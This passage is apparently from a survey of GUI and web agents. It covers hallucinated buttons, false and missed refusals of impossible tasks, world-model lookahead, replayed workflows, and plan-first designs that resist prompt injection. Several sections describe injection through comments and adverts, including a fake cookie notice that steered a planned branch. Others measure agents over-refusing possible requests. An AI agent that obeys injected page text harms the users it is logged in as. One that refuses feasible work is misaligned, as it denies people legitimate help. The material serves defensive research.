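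They used other models to judge the agents' answers, but tested the judges first. They labelled a set of answers by hand, with up to three error types each. The set included correct answers that differed from the reference answer, such as pressing a phone's Back button instead of tapping a back arrow, so that a judge couldn't do well just by comparing the two. If there are $N$ labelled answers, a judge's credibility is

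$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{the judge's label for answer } i \text{ is among the experts' labels}].$$

Three judges qualified: Gemini 3 Flash (81.4%), Seed-1.8 (68.8%) and Qwen3-VL (60.0%). On the easier question of whether an answer contained any hallucination, they were right in 89.8%, 78.7% and 76.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues revised some labels after reading the judges' reasons, when all the annotators agreed. This may have raised the scores a little.

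The trained agent observes, orients, decides and acts, a sequence borrowed from military decision-making. On a shopping page, it first writes down what it sees, such as a price of $209.00 and the condition "Used". It then compares this with the user's goal and its earlier findings, and decides to add the item to the cart. It outputs the click, checks that the click matches the decision, and writes a summary for the next step.

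Training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated 3,000 examples with reasoning written by a larger model. In the second, it produced several answers to each of 6,000 examples, and reinforcement learning favoured those with the highest reward:

$$R = F_1 + F_2 + T(1 + wP).$$

$F_1$ is 1 if the answer has all the required parts, and $F_2$ is 1 if the reasoning follows the prescribed steps. $T$ is 1 if the type of action is right, and $P$ is 1 if its details are right too, such as the location of a click. The weight $w$ is 1 for clicks and 0.5 for typing.

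When the right answer is a click, a correct click earns 4 points and a click in the wrong place earns 3. A well-formatted report that the task can't be completed earns only 2, so the reward favours a guess over a refusal. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model's description of the screen is true. A model could describe a nonexistent arrow and still earn all 4 points if its click was correct.

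Even so, all three models improved on every measure in this table. The hallucination rates are Gemini 3 Flash's.

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Correct steps, AndroidControl | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.18 → 86.62% | 22.58 → 31.31% | 47.22 → 66.72% | 57.54 → 24.98% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 81.90 → 88.67% | 38.52 → 43.58% | 57.23 → 68.19% | 54.46 → 21.28% |
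| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 86.55 → 88.36% | 43.83 → 48.77% | 53.96 → 69.44% | 41.27 → 21.73% |

AndroidControl is a collection of phone tasks, and the column shows results when the agent gets only the overall goal. Some of the training examples came from AndroidControl, so part of that gain may come from familiarity with its tasks.

The hallucination rates come from questions chosen because agents often got them wrong, so they don't measure how common hallucinations are in ordinary use. The rates also vary with the judge, and GUI-Owl-7B's original rate was 54.5% with Gemini 3 Flash but 39.0% with Seed-1.8. Still, every model's rate fell by at least 15 points with all three judges.

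Much of the drop came from ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, imitating examples without the special format reduced the rate from 57.5% to 39.2%. Imitating examples with the format reduced it to 29.3%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 25.0%. Describing the screen first seems to help, but these rates combine all eight types of error, so the reduction in invented elements could be larger or smaller.

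### The price of refusing

Refusing too readily is also a problem. Kwak, Yoon and colleagues (2025) therefore measured both kinds of mistake on OSWorld-G in *MEGA-GUI*. Before their system looks for an element, it prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge from the screen whether the instruction is possible.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro has to do | Impossible requests refused | Possible requests refused |
|---|---|---|
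| Locate the element directly | 38.9% | not reported |
| Answer yes or no | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Give reasons, then answer | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| The same, with the screenshot enlarged twofold | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Give reasons, and say yes at the slightest sign that it is possible | 68.5% | 3.3% |

The test's creators reported the 38.9% figure and found that other models refused between 0% and 18.5% of the impossible requests. Kwak and colleagues chose the last version for their system because it had the fewest false refusals. They credit its success to reasoning before the decision, but a plain yes-or-no question caught just as many impossible requests. Asking about feasibility separately seems to account for most of the gain.

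This result weakens the case for training, because the same model could recognise many more absent elements when asked a different question. Defenders of outside checks could reasonably argue that it supports their view, since a separate question before each action is a check. Supporters of training can reply that a model shouldn't need the question, which also delays every step.

How useful a refusal is depends on how often requests are impossible. In OSWorld-G nearly one item in ten is, and Kwak and colleagues' chosen version would make about 37 correct refusals and 17 false ones. If only 1% of requests were impossible, the share of refusals that were correct would be

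$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.685}{0.01 \times 0.685 + 0.99 \times 0.033} \approx 0.17.$$

About five in six refusals would then be wrong, so an agent with this error rate should look again or ask the user before giving up.

Training a model to refuse can similarly make it worse at tasks it should complete. UI-Venus-1.5 learns to output the impossible coordinates [-1, -1] when the target is absent, and its developers accept that this may slightly lower its scores on tests where every target is present. The effect was more severe in Ganesan and colleagues' small function-calling model, which almost stopped making correct simple calls after it learned to decline.

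Developers usually add only a few refusal examples. *LookAgain* (2026) describes a screenshot model trained in two stages, with about 600 refusal examples among 70,000 in the first and about 300 among 20,000 in the second. Its developers created them by overwriting the target element in ordinary screenshots. If such edits leave a visible patch, a model may learn to look for the patch instead of checking whether the element is there.

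### From screenshots to page text

Some of these results don't apply to agents that read HTML or an accessibility tree. An agent that chooses an element reference can't click the empty space beside an icon, so a better ScreenSpot score is weak evidence of how well it will perform. But these agents probably also assume that a page has a back arrow, because that assumption comes from general knowledge of how pages work and not from the image. The text-reading models in *MIRAGE-Bench* often carried on with impossible tasks.

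GPT-4o refused 69% of the questions about absent elements in GUI-HalluBench's English items, where each question was about one element on one screen. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, it reported the problem in only about 8% of impossible tasks. The two tests differ in many respects, but the contrast supports the idea that models lack the habit of checking for missing elements during a task more than the ability to recognise that an element is missing when asked about it.

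Page text should make the habit easier to teach. A developer can remove an element by deleting its line from the accessibility tree, which leaves no visible patch. A program can also check each element in the model's description against the snapshot and lower the reward for any that isn't there. That would fix the weakness in Jin and colleagues' reward, which doesn't depend on whether the description is true.

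The harder problem is that a task may still be possible when an element is missing. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the screen had no back arrow, but the agent could use the phone's Back command. On a website, the button may be further down the page or inside a closed menu. If training rewards the agent for refusing as soon as it doesn't see the button, the agent will learn to give up before scrolling.

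Evaluators of web agents therefore have to show that a task is impossible by any route. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* makes this easier by using only tasks with a fixed, fully listed set of tools, but websites rarely have such a list. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual test for web agents, includes unachievable tasks for which the only correct answer is "N/A".

Counting "N/A" answers isn't enough to show that an agent notices what is missing. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), one agent ended 17 WebArena tasks with "N/A" and another ended 20, but that category covers every task without an answer, including any that the agent could have completed.

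*HERA* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using pairs of tasks that have the same goal, with a change to the environment that makes one of them impossible. An agent can't pass both by always refusing or by never refusing. Reviewers run a working solution on the possible task. For the impossible one, they identify the obstacle and look for any permitted way around it, because a model's failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible.

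## The view that agents must sometimes plan beyond the page they can see

An agent that clicks only buttons it has seen still has to think about pages it hasn't seen. If a user wants to change the address on an order, and the shop's home page has only the links "Account" and "Help", the agent picks "Account" because it expects to find the order there. Every choice of link includes a guess about the next page, so an agent that made no such guesses couldn't navigate.

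Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, go further and argue that choosing each action from the current page is the wrong default. An agent that works this way cannot see far ahead, because later actions appear only after it has acted, and an early misstep changes everything it sees afterwards. It is also expensive, because it calls a model at every step and works out the same route again whenever a user repeats a task. Their main objection is that it is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a review, a comment or an advert. The agent reads this text just before it decides what to do next, often while logged in as the user.

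Researchers have tried to fix these problems by predicting the next page, replaying a stored workflow, and writing the whole plan before the planner reads any page. All three rely on guesses about pages the agent hasn't seen, so it matters how often those guesses are right.

### How quickly an unchecked plan fails

If an agent plans how to change the delivery address before it sees the pages, its plan might name five elements: an "Account" link, an "Orders" link, a "Change address" button, a "Postcode" box and a "Save" button. If each guess is independently right with probability $p$, a plan that names $n$ unseen elements and checks none of them works with probability $p^n$.

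| Chance that each guess is right | 5 elements | 10 elements | 20 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Assuming the guesses are independent is probably too pessimistic. Suppose nine shops in ten follow every convention and the tenth follows none. Each guess is still right with probability 0.90, but the plan now works 90% of the time, whatever its length. Real sites presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

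Including a second guess for each element also helps. If the second guess is right half the time when the first is wrong, $p$ rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and the ten-element plan works 60% of the time instead of 35%. But the software can use the second guess only if it checks the page while the plan is running and detects that the first was wrong.

### Predicted pages

A world model, in this field, is a model that predicts which page will follow an action. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebEvolver*, made one by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on records of an agent's own browsing. Given the current accessibility tree and an action, it writes out the next tree. The agent uses it to look ahead:

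1. The agent proposes up to three actions.
2. For each one, the world model writes the page that would follow, and the agent chooses its next action on that imagined page. They repeat this to a set depth.
3. GPT-4o gives each imagined sequence a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence on the real site and reads the real page.

A wrong prediction does limited damage because the agent can check it against the page that loads. An agent that expects a "Change address" button may follow the wrong link, but it can then see that the button is missing.

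Fang and colleagues tested this on 473 live-website tasks from the WebVoyager collection. GPT-4o graded both the predicted pages and the agent's success.

| Steps ahead | Overall quality of the predicted page | Similarity to the real page | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 42.5% |
| 1 | 72.9% | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 35.8% | diminishing returns |

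The quality at two steps is close to $0.729^2 \approx 0.53$, which is what independent errors would give, although these are grades rather than probabilities. The agent did best with two steps even though the second predicted page was often poor, so a rough prediction may be enough to rank actions. But on a smaller set of 53 tasks, one step did better than two (28.3% against 24.5%), a difference of about two tasks.

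Some predictions were surprisingly good. The world model listed the options in GitHub's "sort by" menu, such as "most stars", although its fine-tuning data had no clicks on that menu. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the underlying language model's general knowledge. An agent that invents a Submit button probably draws on the same knowledge, but here the software treats the result as a prediction. The world model cannot use general knowledge to predict today's headlines on the BBC's site.

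A predicted page can look plausible and still miss what the action changed. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests for this by giving a judge model the prediction and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action from the same starting point. The judge has to pick the page that followed the original action.

| Source of the prediction | Right page picked |
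|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt | 49.4% |
| Model fine-tuned to write the full next tree | 47.8% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% |
| WebDreamer-7B | 74.5% |
| Model trained on this matching task | 80.8% |

GPT-4o's predictions were no better than chance. Training on full accessibility trees didn't help, possibly because most of a tree stays the same after a click and the one relevant change is easy to miss. *DynaWeb* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for the expected changes before the full tree, which might reduce this problem.

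With GPT-4o as the agent, the specially trained model raised the success rate on a version of WebArena from 13.9%, for an agent that proposed one action at a time, to 28.5%. But an agent that proposed five actions and ranked them without predictions reached 21.8%, so more than half of the gain came from considering alternatives.

Larger training sets haven't produced large gains from looking ahead. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained world models on more than a million browsing records, and their largest model's predictions scored 71.0% for factual accuracy. Looking ahead with WebWorld raised an agent's score on MiniWob, a set of small web tasks, from 64.3% to 65.5% when GPT-4o compared the predicted pages, and to 67.5%, the highest score, when GPT-5 did. Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more useful for making training data than for looking ahead.

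The WebWorld paper warns that its model predicts overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. The data cleaning may be partly responsible, because it removed recorded steps in which the action had no visible effect. A model trained on the remaining steps has little chance to learn that a click can do nothing. If an agent is considering a button that doesn't exist, such a model might predict a confirmation page, which would strengthen the agent's false assumption.

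Agents don't always use predictions well, either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents with access to a simulator hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted its output. Looking ahead also takes many model calls. By Fang and colleagues' formulas, considering three candidate actions two steps ahead requires about 18 calls for each real action. The agent still reads every page in full, so hidden instructions can reach it.

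### Workflows written once and replayed

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes a system that calls a model only once for a repetitive task, such as collecting the same five facts from 500 business profiles. Software first strips the page's HTML of scripts, styling and hidden elements, which shortens it by up to 85%. The model reads the remaining HTML and the user's request, then writes a workflow of selectors, actions and loops. A person reviews the workflow, and a simple program runs it without a model.

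If a task has $N$ steps and runs $M$ times, step $i$ requires the model to read $S_i$ tokens, and each token costs $c$, then the two approaches cost

$$\text{step by step: } M\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,c, \qquad \text{written once: } S\,c,$$

where $S$ is the length of the stripped page. Chundru's example has five steps, 500 runs and 20,000 tokens per page. That makes 2,500 calls and 50 million tokens, for an estimated $150, or about $15 if caching avoids 90% of the cost. Writing the workflow once cost between $0.002 and $0.092, depending on the model.

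Chundru, who works at the automation company Selfotix, tested the system on private business pages. The model wrote a valid workflow in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting data, 47 of 50 at identifying a site's technology, and 8 of 10 at filling in forms. The valid workflows then gave the correct result 95% to 98% of the time. These are good rates for pages that the model has read, but replaying a workflow later also depends on the page staying the same.

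When a stored selector matches nothing, the program stops. A person can then correct the selector or record the missing step. Chundru also describes a design in which a model repairs the selector, but lists automatic rewriting of the workflow as future work.

A selector that matches the wrong element can instead make the workflow fail without an error. Suppose the workflow clicks `#save`, the id of the "Save address" button, and a redesign gives that id to "Save for later". The program would then click the wrong button. Chundru's system would detect an error only if extracted data broke the expected format, and clicking a button extracts no data. The check can also miss wrong data. For example, a selector for a product's price may start to match the crossed-out old price, which is still a valid number.

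Chundru expects such problems to be rare because the model tends to choose selectors based on roles and other stable attributes, and because major redesigns usually happen once or twice a year. The paper does not measure how often stored selectors fail, and Chundru acknowledges that long-term studies are needed. Chundru also argues that a workflow is safer than an agent that might depart from its instructions, because the workflow repeats the same steps exactly. That is true while the selectors are right, but a workflow with a wrong selector will repeat the same mistake 500 times.

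The savings would easily cover the cost of checks. Even if the system rewrote the workflow with the most expensive model before each of the 500 runs, the total would be about $46, less than a third of the uncached estimate. A cheaper precaution, and a small version of the verification cycle, would be to store each button's name and role with its selector and have the system stop unless exactly one element matches all three.

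### Plans that the page can't rewrite

Prompt injection has led to a stricter kind of advance planning. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe an agent for desktop programs and browsers that uses single-shot planning. One model writes the complete plan without ever seeing the screen. A second model looks at the screen while the plan runs, but it can only answer the questions in the plan. An ordinary program uses the answers to choose between branches the planner has already written.

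For the delivery address, a simplified plan might begin like this:

```
screen = describe_screen()
if verify(screen, "a cookie banner is visible"):
    click(find("the button that rejects cookies"))
    screen = describe_screen()
if verify(screen, "the page lists the user's orders"):
    click(find("the latest order"))
else:
    click(find("the link to the user's orders"))
```

A comment with instructions to email the user's files to a stranger can't add an email step, because the program runs only the steps in the plan. The planner also avoids inventing selectors, because it describes each target in words and the second model finds it. The planner must still predict which situations will arise.

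The number of branches depends on how those situations affect the rest of the task. After closing a cookie banner, the agent continues as before, so ten such interruptions need ten branches. But if each of ten yes-or-no questions about the layout changes everything that follows, a complete plan needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths. Foerster and colleagues report that vague tasks, such as those that don't describe the starting screen, require the planner to cover exponentially more branches.

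They compared average plans for AgentDojo, where agents use well-documented tools, and for OSWorld, where they use desktop software and a browser.

| Plans for | Lines of code | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| OSWorld, ordinary prompt | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| OSWorld, prompt to observe, verify and then act | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in the OSWorld plans were alternatives that didn't run in a given attempt, but the extra branches were useful. With three plans for each of 60 tasks, at least one plan succeeded on 11 tasks with the ordinary prompt and on 35 with the longer one. Plans from the ordinary prompt worked only for short tasks such as changing a font size, which fits the survival calculation.

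Foerster and colleagues' headline result is that their system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks when it could see the screen before each action. At least one of five single-shot plans succeeded on 62 of those tasks (57%). With one plan per task, 31 succeeded (28%). A user who can run only one plan would therefore keep about half the headline figure, unless some method can pick the best plan in advance.

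A smaller model, UI-TARS, appeared to improve by 19%, but this gain also depended on the number of attempts. On its own, UI-TARS solved 60 of 339 automatically graded tasks. When a stronger model wrote the plans, the system solved 51 with one plan per task and 77 with up to three.

Single-shot planning stops an attacker from adding steps, but the attacker can still influence which branch of the plan runs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent clicked it because its plan included an instruction to deal with cookie notices.

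### Planning from a site's documentation

Piet and colleagues accept that clicks and selectors are a poor basis for advance planning. A click at the same position can open a product, buy it or delete it, depending on the page. They want the planner to use named operations such as "search products" or "add to cart", with documented inputs and effects. Their proposal therefore depends on a complete list of actions known to exist, but for a whole site rather than one page.

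Six annotators examined 860 WebArena tasks to judge whether a planner with complete and trustworthy documentation could write the program for each task before reading any live content. They judged that an ordinary program would be enough for 81% of the tasks. The other 19% would also need a model to interpret text, for example to decide whether a review is negative, but that model couldn't change the plan. In their judgement, none of the tasks required a new plan halfway through. No agent ran the tasks to test these judgements, and the documentation they assumed may not describe an interface that exists, since the official interface of WebArena's forum software supports only 33% of the forum tasks.

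In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the missing interfaces by hand for four WebArena sites and tested an agent called Baya. Baya writes a Python program from the documentation, tests it against simulated replies, and then runs it on the real site. They compared Baya with two agents that chose one action at a time, and averaged the results over three models and 581 tasks.

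| Agent | Tasks completed | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Step by step, browser and the same interfaces | 66.7% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 77.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |

This is the best evidence that an agent can plan well without looking at the live site first. The middle row is the most useful comparison because that agent had the same documentation as Baya. The advantage varied by model, from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the shop's administration site, Luna did better working step by step, at 89.3% against 78.7%. Chow and colleagues suggest that some tasks are simpler on the page. For example, reordering an item may take one click on "Reorder" instead of separate calls to create a basket, add the item and supply an address.

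Baya cost more than the other agents for a single task, so planning ahead saves money only if someone reuses the program. Chow and colleagues also had to build and document the interfaces first, and the table doesn't include that work.

Documentation can also be wrong. In one example, the documentation marks the quantity of a wishlist item as optional, but the server rejects requests without it. Baya's tests can't detect this error because their simulated replies are based on the documentation. When the program fails on the real site, the planner receives the error message and tries again, up to three times. The messages may contain technical details, such as a missing field, but no text from the site's users. Even an agent that plans before looking at the site therefore needs some feedback from it.

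Some of the interface functions also run a hidden browser that finds page elements by stored selectors, so they can break in the same ways as Chundru's workflows. Chow and colleagues still prefer agents that work step by step for sites that change often, tasks that require exploration, and tasks that span many sites. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* similarly recommends full plans for uniform, highly structured sites and step-by-step planning for dynamic or partly observable ones.

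### Hiding only what strangers wrote

For most websites, nobody has written such documentation, and the two goals conflict. Security favours planning before looking, because any text that the planner reads could change the plan. Grounding favours looking before planning, because the planner can't otherwise know which buttons exist. But a page snapshot usually mixes two kinds of content. It can be written as

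$$o_t = (u_t, v_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the site's own content, such as its menus and buttons, and $v_t$ is content from other people, such as comments and adverts. An agent needs $u_t$ to ground most of its actions, while the attacks that worry Piet and colleagues come through $v_t$.

*Plan-and-Act* (2025) divides the work between two models. A planner writes steps such as "Navigate to the Contributors section", and a second model finds the matching link in the current HTML. This keeps selectors out of the plan, but Piet and colleagues object that the second model still reads the whole page while choosing actions, so instructions hidden there can mislead it.

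In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) describe software that replaces third-party content with placeholders such as "user comment" before the agent sees the page. The agent can still see the site's own buttons and fields, so it can work step by step. If it needs information from a comment, it sends a question to an isolated model, which has to answer with a number, a date, true or false, or an item from a fixed list. Instructions hidden in the comment can make the answer wrong, but they can't reach the agent as text.

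On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three agents did about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to read. On GitLab, the agents did slightly worse with masking because some tasks require free text, such as the feature an issue requests. They recovered the lost performance when the isolated model could return text that the user had approved. None of the attacks in a separate test succeeded.

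Chow and colleagues compared masking with Baya on 154 GitLab tasks. Baya completed 92.9% of them at $0.70 per task, and the masked agent completed 75.3% at $4.01 per task. But Baya relied on an interface with more than a thousand operations, while Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 selectors per site to mark the untrusted content.

The guarantee holds only if those marks are correct and the site's owner is honest. Owners could add the marks, but few have a reason to yet. Nikolić and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer the marks from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that hidden instructions couldn't influence the model. They compared the inferred marks with labels made by hand, counting each kind of element once.

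| Site | Marked by both | Marked only by the model | Marked only by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The last column shows content that would reach the agent unmasked. The column before it shows content that the software would hide unnecessarily. If the hidden content includes a button, the agent has to ask the isolated model about it or guess what it does.

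Marks that use selectors can also go out of date. When a redesign renames the comment section, the old selector matches nothing, and the comments appear in the agent's snapshot with no error raised. Chundru's program would stop at that point, and masking software could likewise withhold a page when an expected mark is missing.

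## Whether restricting the choice removes the error or changes its form

Limiting an agent to elements on the page stops it from clicking an invented button, but it may then click a real button that does something else. Critics therefore suspect that the restriction hides the error instead of removing it.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) counted invalid actions under three action formats. They ran 104 tasks on live websites with three small models: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model judged the final results and agreed with a human on 43 of 50.

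They also measured planning, execution and replanning separately. In planning, a model reads the task and the site's home page and writes a list of subgoals, such as searching for a product and filtering by price. In execution, it chooses browser actions for each subgoal, and a language model checks whether the page shows the intended effect. In replanning, which follows a failed attempt, the model receives the history and writes a new plan.

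### Three ways to write an action

An action counted as invalid if it didn't target a real element in the DOM.

| Format | What the model writes | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full action | the type of action, a selector, the element's text and any value | 34.0% |
| Number | the number of an action on a list | 2.0% |
| Wider set | a command such as click, search or "goto", with an element's number if needed | 3.0% |

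One of the published prompts lists the available actions and has the model write one out in full, changing only the value and the explanation. Some of the 34% may therefore be real elements that the model copied incorrectly.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao found that the model failed differently in each format. When it was uncertain, it invented an action if it had to write one in full, and chose arbitrarily if it had to pick a number. With the wider set, it often fell back on a Google search or on goto, which opens an address that the model supplies.

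The paper gives no rate for the arbitrary choices, but it reports that 32% of GPT-5 nano's goto actions led to pages that didn't exist. The 3.0% invalid rate probably leaves these out, because if it included them, goto could account for at most $0.03/0.32 \approx 9\%$ of all actions, yet the paper describes goto as one of the commands the models strongly preferred.

The 32% also leaves out some invented addresses. GPT-5 nano classified pages as existing or not by whether they displayed any information, so an invented address that happened to open a real page was not counted. But a real page that failed to load could have been counted as nonexistent.

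The instructions caused some of these jumps. The execution prompt allowed only a search or goto as the first action, although the planning prompt had instructed the model to assume the user was already on the site's home page. About one action in six took place outside the intended site. In one example, the agent took information from Wikipedia when the task was about ESPN's site.

### An order page with no return button

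Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and writes out each target in full. At the rates in the table, 34 of those actions are invalid. If the agent chooses from a numbered list instead, 2 are invalid, and the other 32 become actions on real elements.

One of the 32 might come from a request to return a pair of shoes. The agent wants a "Return item" button, but the order page has only "Contact seller", "Track parcel" and "Buy again". If the agent writes out its target, it gets an error and the order stays as it was. If it has to pick a number, three things can happen:

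- "Contact seller" is correct, because this shop handles returns by message.
- "Track parcel" is harmless and wastes a step.
- "Buy again" orders a second pair.

Let $c$, $h$ and $d$ be the numbers of correct, harmless and harmful clicks among the 32, so $c + h + d = 32$. Count an invalid or harmless action as one wasted step, and let a harmful click cost as much as $L$ wasted steps. The 32 invalid actions cost 32 steps, and the clicks that replace them cost $h + dL$. The list is better when

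$$h + dL < 32, \quad \text{that is,} \quad L < 1 + \frac{c}{d}.$$

| Correct | Harmless | Harmful | Invalid rate | The list is better if a harmful click costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 2 | 2% | 13 wasted steps |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 2% | 2 wasted steps |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 2% | 1.2 wasted steps |

The invalid rate falls from 34% to 2% in every row, so it doesn't indicate which outcome occurred. Even the result in the first row may not be worthwhile on a page where one click places an order, since most people would rather have an agent waste 13 steps than have it order shoes they don't want.

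The split between correct, harmless and harmful clicks in the real experiment is unknown. It is less likely to resemble the first row, because the choices were reportedly arbitrary and arbitrary choices would seldom be correct. In one published example, an agent that was supposed to filter by the "Safety department" clicked a button labelled "Safety" and arrived at a page about the company's safety practices. The click was valid and harmless but did not help with the task.

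### Valid actions and finished tasks

The success rates come from runs with the wider set, so they can't show whether moving from full actions to numbers helped agents finish more tasks. But an agent can fail most tasks even when nearly all its actions are valid. With plans written by people, only about 3% of GPT-5 nano's actions were invalid, yet it completed 38.5% of the plans and 36.4% of the tasks.

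By a rough calculation, those 3% could explain at most about 26 of the 64 failures in every 100 runs. The other two models took about 8 to 11 actions per task. If GPT-5 nano took ten, and invalid actions occurred independently, about $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$ of its runs would contain none. Even if every run with an invalid action failed, about 38 failures in every 100 runs would have had another cause.

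One candidate is actions that do nothing. Aghzal, Stein and Yao found that 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions left the DOM unchanged.

| | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with human plans | 36.4% | 29.2% | 17.3% |
| Actions that changed nothing | 34.2% | 23.6% | 41.2% |
| Goto actions that led nowhere | 32.0% | 25.3% | 31.2% |
| Failures involving repeated actions | 10.4% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

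Showing that the errors turned into clicks that had no effect would require knowing how many valid full actions also changed nothing, so the similarity between the 34.2% and the 34.0% of invalid full actions is not enough. The 34.2% may also include useful actions, since the wider set has commands for saving information and giving the final answer, and neither needs to change the page.

Claude Haiku had the lowest rates of idle actions and bad addresses but completed fewer tasks than GPT-5 nano, so none of these rates can replace task completion as a measure of success.

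One run shows how an agent can fail with mostly valid actions. The task was to find deals for the Great Escape park on the website of Six Flags, an amusement-park company. The agent searched Google and clicked a result for a different park, Great Adventure. It then opened a page listing the company's parks and tried to select "Great Escape Park" from a menu. The selection failed, so the agent twice clicked the menu and tried again. It never reached the deals, and the check after the subgoal correctly found that it hadn't selected the park.

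*AgentOccam* (2024) describes an agent whose success rate on WebArena was 26.6 percentage points above that of similar plain agents. Its developers changed both the set of actions and the page text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fewer invalid actions.

### Plans with preconditions

A better plan might stop an agent from looking for a missing button in the first place. Aghzal, Stein and Yao compared plans in ordinary English with plans in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that researchers have long used for automated planning. In PDDL, each action has parameters, preconditions and effects. For a change of delivery address, one definition might be:

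```
(:action change_address
  :parameters   (?postcode)
  :precondition (order-page-open)
  :effect       (address-changed))
```

GPT-5 nano's PDDL plans contained exact matches for 67.7% of the steps in human plans, compared with 60.6% for its English plans. Agents also carried out the PDDL plans almost as well as the human plans, and better than the English ones.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao argue that English plans tend to be too specific and to assume details about the site. A formal plan, written in PDDL, can be shorter and still contain an assumption about the page. In the Six Flags task, the English plan named a "Park of Preference" control, while the PDDL plan said only to select the park. But the PDDL plan also began by opening a deals section, with no alternative if there wasn't one. The English plan did include an alternative, which was to look under tickets and prices.

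The model also writes the preconditions and effects. The prompt for these definitions includes the rule that carrying out an action satisfies its effects, which is true inside a formal plan but not on a website. The agent therefore depends on the later check to find out whether the address has changed.

One round of replanning raised GPT-5 nano's success substantially but Gemini's very little. The new plans resembled human plans less than the first ones did, yet the agent completed more of their subgoals, probably because the model had more information about the site when it replanned, including which actions had failed. But a second attempt with the old plan would probably also succeed on some tasks, so a fair comparison would test that too.

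The resemblance scores also require caution. The share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5% after replanning. But if the model rates the old plan as salvageable, the prompt calls for only the remaining steps, so some of the "missing" steps may already have been finished.

*WebDART* (2026) offers some evidence from other tasks that replanning helps. Its agent revises the plan whenever it finds something useful on a new page, such as a filter. On complex web chores, it succeeded up to 13.7 percentage points more often than earlier agents. It also divides each task into navigation, extraction and execution, so replanning may account for only part of the improvement.

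### When a filter removes the right element

As with Mind2Web's shortlist, a filter can leave out the element that the agent needs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, describe a filter that works from keywords. A planner looks at a screenshot and writes the next step, such as finding the destination field and typing "NYC". A model turns this into keywords with weights, and a fixed program scores every interactive element:

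$$S(e) = \sum_{k}\sum_{x} w_k\,\alpha(k,x)\,\beta(x).$$

Here $x$ is a piece of text attached to element $e$, and $w_k$ is the weight of keyword $k$. The factor $\alpha$ is highest for an exact match and zero if nothing matches, and $\beta$ gives visible text more weight than hidden attributes such as an id. The 20 highest-scoring elements go to a model that chooses the action.

When the step description was correct, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters chose the right action in 46.80% of cases from the unfiltered HTML and in 88.28% from the filtered HTML. Nearly all the elements it chose among were real in both conditions, so a shorter list evidently helps for reasons other than excluding elements that are not on the page.

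Readers can also use the published figures to separate steps where the filter left out the target from steps where the target was on the list but the model chose wrongly.

| Model | Right action | Target lost | Wrong choice, target on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 3B model | 88.3% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 14.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8% | 10.8% | 15.4% |

When the target is lost, the model can pick a wrong element or use the FAIL command to report that it can't complete the task. The accuracy score counts both as errors, although reporting a problem is much safer than clicking the wrong button.

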